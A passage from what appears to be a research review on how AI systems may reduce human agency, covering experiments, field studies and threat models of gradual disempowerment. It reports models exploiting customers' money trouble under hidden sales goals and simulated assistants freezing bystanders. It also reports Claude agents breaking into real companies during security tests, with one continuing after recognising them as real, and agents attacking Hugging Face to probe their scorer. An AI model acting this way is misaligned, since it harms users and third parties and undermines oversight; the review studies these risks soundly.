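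Targeting can also appear without training on ratings, if someone supplies the goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden instruction to sell the option they would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight must choose between a \$420 refund and a \$150 voucher. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. With it, the model cited the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and twelve of them used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies.

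Together with Williams and colleagues' results, this means that most of the models Jiang and colleagues tested can already use a person's weak point to serve a purpose, and that training on ratings is one way they can acquire that purpose. How much people would change is a separate question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found, in experiments with participants in the US, the UK and India, that a model's tendency to manipulate does not reliably predict its success, as Jiang and colleagues report.

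### Measuring influence directly

A person whose assistant lies about a booking has less control over her trip, but none of these studies measured control itself. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured it in small simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, where a user and a bystander walk towards goals that move once reached. An assistant learns to help the user, and its training does not account for the bystander.

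The measure is effective empowerment. For a person $i$ in state $s$, with an assistant that follows the policy $\pi_A$, it is

$$E_i^H(s;\pi_A) = I\!\left(A^i_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s\right).$$

Here $A^i_{0:H-1}$ is the person's next $H$ actions, $S_H$ is the state that follows them, and $I$ is mutual information, which is how much one learns about the state from knowing the actions. Suppose someone picks one of four directions at random and takes a single step. In open space each direction leads to a different square, so her choice gives 2 bits of information about where she ends up. If boxes block two directions, she stays put half the time, and the figure falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, it is zero, because she stays put whatever she chooses. Calculating the measure does not require knowing what she wants.

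Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, giving slightly less weight to later moments. The learned assistant has disempowered the bystander if this total is lower than it would have been under a reference assistant.

They also prove a theorem about when the bystander loses empowerment. Some of the assistant's actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would do. If the learned assistant takes these actions often enough that the bystander's losses outweigh any gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up with less. For example, if ten extra actions each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.3 bits, the bystander loses 3 bits, so gains of 2 bits elsewhere would still leave a net loss of 1 bit. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic. It is useful mainly because it doesn't refer to what the assistant knows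 or intends, and because it draws attention to how often an assistant takes such actions, not just whether they are available.

In the experiments, the assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to work out the user's current goal and help the user reach it. Yang and colleagues also varied what the assistant could do, and tested each set of abilities on 100 randomly generated layouts. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

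| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant did not always do more damage. With the empowerment objective, an assistant that could move any box did less damage than one that had to stand next to the box, possibly because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The choice of objective mattered most when the assistant was most capable. Yang and colleagues suggest that a moving bystander interferes with reaching the inferred goal, so an assistant pursuing that goal benefits from freezing the bystander. The empowerment score was calculated as if the bystander moved at random, so the assistant gained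 little from freezing them.

These percentages, however, compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant that acts at random. That differs from having no assistant, because a random assistant sometimes moves a box that is in the bystander's way. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is, so the bystander counts as disempowered without having lost anything. The generated layouts also start with the user hemmed in by boxes, so the rates apply to worlds where there is a lot of rearranging to do.

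The calculation is also narrower than the formula. It measures how much a person's first action reveals about their position three steps later, assuming that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random in between. It therefore reflects boxes the assistant has already put in the person's way, but not the assistant's readiness to block the next attempt. Influence over one's position on a grid is only a small part of human agency, which includes forming aims as well as acting on them.

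The assistant learned by trial and error, and its self-model, if it had one, covered only its own position. The score it trained on involved simulating future moves, but the assistant did not need to simulate them itself. Freezing the bystander would still count as a means in Ward and colleagues' sense if the assistant had no reason to freeze a bystander who was going to stand still anyway. Leaving the bystander in the corner would not count as a means.

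As one remedy, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Somebody would also have to decide how much each person's influence should count, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them could do.

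Some of the losses in Disempower-Grid lasted for the rest of the 50-step episode. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal itself. The bystander kept trying to reach the goal and failing. This loss technically met the definition of irreversible, since the bystander could not move the boxes or the assistant. But the simulated bystander followed a fixed rule and could not do what a real person might, such as complain, adapt or turn the assistant off.

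## Evidence from systems in use

Unlike the simulated bystander, real users can complain about a social media feed, change its settings or delete the app. Field experiments have measured how feeds affect these users' opinions, feelings and habits, but have not measured agency itself.

### Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking on Twitter (now X) with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking favoured emotionally charged posts that were hostile to political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected for them. Engagement, the proxy objective of a system in use, therefore differed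 from what people said they wanted.

Users' stated preferences are also an imperfect standard. When the researchers ranked posts by these preferences instead, angry and partisan posts became rarer, but the new ranking may have reinforced echo chambers. The audit also could not test for intent, because only the company could run the test that Ward and colleagues' definition requires. It would have to make users equally hostile whatever they saw, retrain the ranking and check whether it still favoured the same posts.

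In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing hostile posts makes people more hostile. In the summer before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that re-sorted their feeds as they loaded, so the researchers did not need X's cooperation. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension either moved flagged posts down participants' feeds or added more of them for a week, while control groups kept their original feeds.

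People who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling, but the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true warming could be tiny. Seeing fewer flagged posts also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards. They ran that survey the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

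About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Carlsmith and Schmidt both rely on people to notice passive harm. This result suggests that people may miss a small change in their own feed, but researchers with a control group could still detect it.

The experiment shows that a feed can change people's feelings, but the researchers chose which posts to promote, and X's own algorithm might choose differently. In further analysis, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts attracted no more than milder political ones. On that basis, an engagement optimiser would show more political posts but would not particularly favour the most hostile ones. This seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' audit, although the two teams defined hostility differently and studied the platform at different times.

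Changing what a feed promotes may have little effect on how much people use or enjoy a platform. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in the time people spent on X or in how often they posted. In a two-month trial covering about 20 million posts, a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable (Northwestern University, 2026). These results support Carlsmith's expectation that people can reduce passive harm by changing what a system promotes, which Carroll's simulated recommenders also suggested. They do not establish whether the change would undo effects that a feed has already had.

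### Whether the effects outlast the algorithm

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. This changed the political content those users saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but the researchers reported in 2023 detecting no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The algorithm may never have influenced those attitudes, or it may have already changed them in ways that switching it off did not reverse.

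Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tried to distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paying them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, about three quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had used the chronological one. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, for people who switched feeds compared with those who stayed on the feed they started with.

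| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none from switching it off are. Switching it on moved an overall index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. It did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. Because three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed, the study would probably have detected a reversal from switching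 it off if it had been as large as the original shift.

However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers had to infer that its effect persisted by comparing two groups of people. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release about the study, overstates the evidence by presenting this persistence as something the study showed directly. The groups differed from the start, since using the chronological feed required an active choice. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference in results, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain it.

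The researchers have better evidence that the algorithm changed what people would see after leaving it. People who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists. The researchers worked out what these people would see if they returned to the chronological feed, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This comparison is within a single randomised group, so differences between the two groups cannot explain the result.

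Such a change can last without being irreversible. A user can easily unfollow an account, but someone who has come to like it may see no reason to. A shift in opinion is also not by itself a loss of agency. However, the study weakens the assumption that switching a system off will return people to where they were, because stopping the algorithm may prevent further change without undoing the earlier change.

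It is also unclear who or what produced the political tilt. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one. The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal ones. A system that only maximised engagement could produce this pattern as a side effect, but an owner who preferred it could also produce it deliberately. Gauthier and colleagues say that effects like these depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite a study that found a tilt to the right after Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

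None of these experiments examined what the ranking systems represented internally, but the results can be explained without a self-model. If the tilt was a side effect, the results are good evidence that a system without a self-model can change real people. If the owner chose the tilt, they are instead evidence of what a human planner can do with a feed.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

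An assistant can respond to what a person tells it about her life, so it could influence her decisions more directly than a feed could. *Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her values, or her actions do not fit her values. In its example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her into thinking the forest was only scrubland, pressure her into caring more about economic needs, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

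This definition covers what happens in a particular situation, not what the person is able to do. The woman whose assistant misstated her position could still write her own comment next time. The rate of situational disempowerment alone is therefore not enough to establish whether people are keeping or losing their agency, in the sense of a capacity to shape their future.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user deeply values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had a Claude model rate each conversation from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort someone's view of reality, given to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate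 potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The study also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some then acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people may not realise they have been misled or may not return to the chat to say so. But the study has no comparison group, and some of these people might have reached the same beliefs through a friend or a search engine, so the figures do not measure how much harm Claude caused.

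The researchers separately examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users had adopted a distorted belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received one far less often than average, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret. Users seem to rate harmful conversations poorly when they recognise the harm, but sometimes rate them well when they don't.

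This is the kind of incentive that led Williams and colleagues' models to mislead users. It may not have the same effect on a commercial assistant, which also learns from other signals. The researchers tested a standard preference model, which is used in training assistants and scores replies by how much people would like them. They had it choose from up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. So the preference model neither favoured such answers, as users appeared to, nor selected against them.

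Potential disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal crises, for example, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study provides little evidence about intent or self-models. Flattering agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality. Users usually asked for it, but a transcript does not establish why a model agreed. Whether any harm lasts is even harder to judge, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately rather than following users over time.

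### Whether assistants support agency

HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon and colleagues, treats agency as a capacity, but it measures assistants' replies, not their effects on people. The researchers had one language model write 500 requests from imaginary users for each of six behaviours, and had another model mark the replies of 25 assistants out of ten. The table gives the average marks as percentages.

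| Behaviour that supports agency | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for missing information | 24.2% |
| Respecting a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Helping a user learn without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
| Declining to act as a partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Supporting a person's agency can mean going along with her or resisting her, and few developers' models did well at both. Anthropic's models scored 59.5% on leaving important decisions to users but 25.1% on respecting unusual values, such as a strong liking for palindromes. xAI's models scored 17.8% and 52.0% respectively on the same measures.

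Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on keeping social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Greater capability evidently does not guarantee more support for agency, at least by this measure. All the models tested are now at least a year old, so the scores are better evidence for that general point than for how today's assistants behave.

People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people scored some of the same replies as the scoring model, they agreed with one another less than the model agreed with their average score. A user who wants a quick answer may reasonably prefer an assistant that doesn't ask questions. A low score for one reply to an imaginary user also does not mean that anyone has lost any agency.

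For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and, for some, observation at home or at work. Participants consistently said that AI had made them more capable. One father had learned enough about autism services to judge whether his son's clinicians were competent. An American business owner kept using a chatbot even after it left her without a promised investor presentation hours before the meeting. She credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

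If she is right, the chatbot helped her escape a serious and possibly lasting loss of agency. But the study measures how capable people feel, and Mitelut and colleagues point out that this can differ from how capable they are. Some participants worried that they were becoming less able to think for themselves. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that an immediate boost may not lead to lasting ability or power. Several of them work at Google, which sells AI chatbots. They also recruited only daily users, so the study leaves out people who had tried chatbots and given up.

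Participants with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. *Who's in Charge?* found more potential for disempowerment in conversations with vulnerable users. Both studies could be describing the same sort of person, someone in difficulty who relies on a chatbot, feels more in control because of it, and is more vulnerable to its mistakes. Neither study followed such people for long enough to tell which effect is stronger. Even participants who felt more capable in their own lives rarely felt they had more influence over society, and one German participant described feeling powerless over what AI would do to it.

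### Models that mistook real targets for a simulation

Feeds and assistants mostly affect people through what they show or say, but AI agents can also act directly on computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that did so while mistaken about their own situation. Three Claude models were taking part in security exercises that required them to retrieve hidden information from another machine. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside partner had left internet access open by mistake, and the models entered the systems of three real organisations.

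The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, attacked one company in four runs. In every run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that if it was on the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and would not be acceptable. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never reconsidered, and when real systems responded to its actions, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

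The newest, an internal research model, also treated its targets as simulated for most of its run. It later noticed that the system it had entered had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns against concluding much from three incidents in three different exercises. Anthropic is also reporting on its own models, and its account relies partly on their written reasoning, which can be inaccurate. The research model's behaviour gives limited support to the view that a capable system would stop itself. However, it had already broken into a real company by the time it corrected its belief about where it was, and there is no sign that it questioned whether its goal was worth pursuing.

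The belief that they were in a test led models to do harm they might otherwise have avoided. People who study AI tests usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave well only while it thinks it is being tested. The models did represent their own situation, so these were not cases of optimisation without a self-model. An accurate self-model might have prevented some of the harm, as it eventually did with the research model, but it was not enough in the case of Opus 4.7.

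Under Ward and colleagues' definition, intent depends on what the agent believes, so Mythos 5 could intend to complete its attack without intending to harm any real organisation. Opus 4.7's actions are harder to excuse after it recognised that the company was real. Even then, the harm to the company was probably a side effect of retrieving the information, and Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. By contrast, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, inferred in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that jointly broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

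The Claude incidents harmed real organisations but did not cause lasting harm to human agency. They are more troubling as evidence that harm can go unnoticed, in this case for up to three months. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not detected anything, but they could still begin repairs once they were told.

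## What makes a loss of human agency permanent

The companies that Anthropic's models broke into could begin repairs once they heard about the attacks, because they still had staff who understood their systems and managers who could order changes. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation to machines stays reversible when people retain effective decision rights, have something to replace the machines with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper also warns that evidence for one step towards permanent disempowerment is not evidence for the next. For example, people who have handed over a decision may still be able to take it back.

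Five mechanisms might stop people from regaining lost agency. Their skills can fade, their preferences can change until they no longer miss what they lost, and their beliefs can harden as they and their AI models learn from each other. Institutions can also stop depending on people, and anyone who tries to withdraw can lose out to competitors. Researchers have measured skill loss in hospitals, but the case for the last two mechanisms rests mostly on argument and historical comparison.

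### Skills that fade

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots in the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

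In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused and motivated without it.

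However, Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. Examinations with software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference is not statistically significant. Seeing patients with fewer adenomas would lower the detection rates both with and without software. Fading skill could lower both too, but only if the software failed to make up for it. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these matter more for cancer.

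*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found none. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of detection software. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

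| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the software differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software, but they did not observe a recovery in their trial. Nobody tested the Norwegian doctors without software during the middle phase, so they may never have lost any skill to recover. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change.

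The doctors in both studies had already learned to find growths by eye and could presumably practise again. The loss would be harder to reverse if nobody had learned the skill. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. When people expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to spend money and years training humans for it, and the shortage of trained humans then makes the machine more necessary. If a profession with 30-year careers stopped training newcomers today, about half its members would be gone in 15 years, including many of the people who could teach.

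Using AI in training need not have this effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning with the software improved trainees' later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

People have also recovered skills they had let go. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. This was fairly easy, since textbooks and teachers still existed. Fogbank, a classified material in American nuclear warheads, was harder to recover. When the government needed more of it in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. Engineers took years to reproduce it, and found that the original process had depended on an impurity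 whose importance its makers had not recognised. The government succeeded because it knew exactly what was missing, could pay for the search and still had old samples to compare. A society that had forgotten how to run its own courts or hospitals might have none of these advantages.

### Preferences that change until nobody misses the option

People who lose an option may stop wanting it, and then they have little reason to recover it. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach must be sour.

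Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI could have this effect even if it did exactly what its users wanted. They focus on "intent-aligned" systems, which recommend whatever a person would approve of, given that person's goals. In their view, such a system leaves the user to judge safety. Users who don't notice their options narrowing will keep approving the recommendations that narrow them. A person with simple, predictable goals is also easier to satisfy, so optimising for approval may favour recommendations that simplify what people want.

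They illustrate this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. The value the person places on each option drifts at random. After 10,000 choices without AI, the person still regularly chooses all four options. The researchers then add an AI system that recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation slightly raises that option's value, by one two-hundredth of the size of the random changes. By the end, the person almost always chooses the same option.

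Such a small nudge can matter because random changes mostly cancel out, whereas nudges in the same direction add up. If each random change has a size of 1, the typical distance from the starting point after 10,000 of them is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100,$$

while 10,000 nudges towards a single option add up to

$$10{,}000 \times 0.005 = 50.$$

The nudge starts out 200 times smaller than a single random change but ends up half as large as the combined effect of the random changes. It also favours whichever option is ahead, so an early lead tends to grow.

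The simulation shows that options can disappear without deception or power-seeking. This result may not hold for real assistants, because the simulation assumes that recommending an option always makes it more attractive, whereas real people get bored and some resent advice. The simulated AI also directly changed how much the person valued things, which is the point in dispute. When the AI used only the person's original preferences, it still narrowed their choices, but less. A fixed limit on how far the AI could reduce an option's value preserved the choices much better, a result that Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

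If someone switched the simulated AI off, only random drift could restore the other options. Such a loss can last without being irreversible, as with the changes in whom X users followed. It can become irreversible if the option disappears because too few people want it. A language can die this way when parents in each generation prefer to raise their children in another one.

Even then, recovery is sometimes possible. Hebrew had almost no native speakers for well over a thousand years, but enthusiasts were able to revive it as an everyday language in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because Jews had kept reading, writing and praying in it. Habits can also weaken after a break. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, and report in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* that the participants used it less afterwards. The participants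 still had friends and pastimes outside Facebook to go back to, which suggests that a changed preference is most likely to last where it has spread to everyone a person knows.

### Beliefs that people and models feed back to each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a feedback loop between language models and their users could reduce the variety of people's beliefs and lock in some that are false. A model picks up common beliefs from human writing and repeats them to its users, who become more confident in them and write accordingly. Developers then train the next model on that writing.

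Counting the same evidence twice is enough to drive such a loop. Suppose a community's belief rests on ten observations. A model repeats the belief with matching confidence, and people treat its answer as ten further observations. They now write as if they had twenty, and the next model learns from what they write. After five rounds the belief has the weight of 320 observations, although nobody has observed anything new. Eleven contrary observations would have outweighed the belief at the start, but it would now take 321. The loop would do no harm if people recognised the model's answer as a repetition of their own opinion.

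Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with language models as the users. They also examined records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models and found that the diversity of ideas in them dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but there are other explanations. A new version may attract different users, or the same users may give it different work. People can also bring a narrower range of ideas to a chatbot without holding a narrower range of beliefs. The records cover too short a period to show that any false belief became permanent.

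Communities have abandoned false beliefs that their own teaching reinforced. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and taught their students the same. In the 1980s, the Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked most ulcers to a bacterium. Many specialists resisted the idea, but antibiotics became standard treatment in the 1990s. The evidence came from patients' stomachs and didn't depend on what doctors believed. Political and moral beliefs, and beliefs about whether an AI system is serving people well, can rarely be tested so clearly. If people also came to depend on AI models to collect and interpret new evidence, they might lose the kind of independent evidence that corrected the doctors.

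### Institutions that stop depending on people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through many small, sensible-looking decisions to replace people with machines. They first claim that economies, states and cultures mostly, though imperfectly, serve human interests today. People keep these systems serving human interests partly by explicit means, such as voting or boycotting a company, but the researchers think it matters even more that the systems cannot function without people.

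Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. If a government treats them badly enough, they can strike or refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have needed enough living followers to spread them.

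If AI takes over people's work, they lose the influence that came with it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on taxes. Their governments tend to be less responsive to citizens, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. AI systems could also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, for instance by making products more addictive.

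One institution may be unable to correct another. A government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them. Companies would meanwhile have the money and the motive to influence politics and public opinion. In the milder outcome that the researchers describe, people are well off but have little say. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because machines put these to more profitable use.

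In an earlier essay, *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes society much better at achieving what it can measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. A police force might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. Each system would look successful by its own figures, and people would gradually lose the ability to steer society. This part of his account requires only strong optimisation of proxy objectives. He also expected training to produce some patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, which could cause a sudden breakdown later. That part is closer to the view that lasting harm needs a planner.

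Kulveit and colleagues add a reason why recovery might fail. People have often regained power from governments that had taken it away, but those governments still needed them. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic rulers invested in educating their people, and both countries became democracies within two generations. In Poland, striking workers forced the communist government to recognise Solidarity, an independent trade union, in 1980. The government soon suppressed it, but had to negotiate with it in 1989 as the economy failed, and Solidarity won the elections that followed. A government whose factories, offices and police ran without people could have ignored the strikes. The historical record of recovery is encouraging, but it comes entirely from governments that needed their people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need would disappear.

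The argument is weaker on whether institutions serve only those they need. Norway has had a large oil income for decades and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found the oil. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen a country in which almost no one's work was necessary, so neither Norway nor the oil states that became autocracies closely match that situation. Still, the examples suggest that strong laws and voting rights could outlast the economic dependence that helped create them, if people secure them early.

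### Competition that punishes whoever withdraws

People might see all this coming and still be unable to stop it by acting alone. AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described such a case in 2023, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. Companies automate their internal decisions to work faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually the companies form a closed "production web" that supplies itself and has no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

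The preference for automated partners is what makes withdrawal expensive. Suppose that keeping a human in charge of major decisions is worth 6 units a year to a company, because it avoids mistakes and reassures customers. The human costs 2 units in salary and delay, plus up to 10 more in lost deals, depending on the share $s$ of trading partners that have automated. The company does better with the human as long as

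$$2 + 10s < 6,$$

so until 40% of its partners have automated. Past that point each company gains by dropping the human, and once all have done so, any company that brought the human back would pay 12 units for a benefit of 6. Yet if they all went back together, each would be 4 units better off. The figures are invented, but they show how every company can be stuck in an arrangement that none of them prefers.

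Groups can still escape this trap after individuals no longer can, so a binding agreement could undo it. Countries did something similar with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join became costly too. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. But only a few companies made the chemicals, and governments had substitutes for them. AI is useful for far more purposes, and rival governments may see it as a military necessity. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries limited AI, people would have the least influence in the most powerful economies.

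In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that people would go extinct by gradually ceding control to human-level AI after its invention, with most of the risk between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal estimate, and there are no comparable past cases to base it on. His account of the production web is more useful because regulators can look for early signs of it, such as companies that will only deal with automated partners.

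### The case that people would keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to transform society over decades and under human control, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the spread of those products through society. The spread is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. In areas such as medicine, safety rules slow the spread further.

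Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. Even a very capable system can do only what its permissions and resources allow, and people can control these with audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of setting tasks for AI systems and supervising them. They do not think competition will remove these controls, because unreliable systems are bad for business and regulators can make them more so. Self-driving car companies with poor safety records, for instance, have tended to fall behind.

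This is a strong reply to much of the case for permanent loss. Slow change gives doctors time to notice that they are missing adenomas, hospitals time to schedule practice without software, and voters time to see a policy's effects before it becomes universal. If supervision becomes an important human job, people will also keep the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose, because supervisors can strike.

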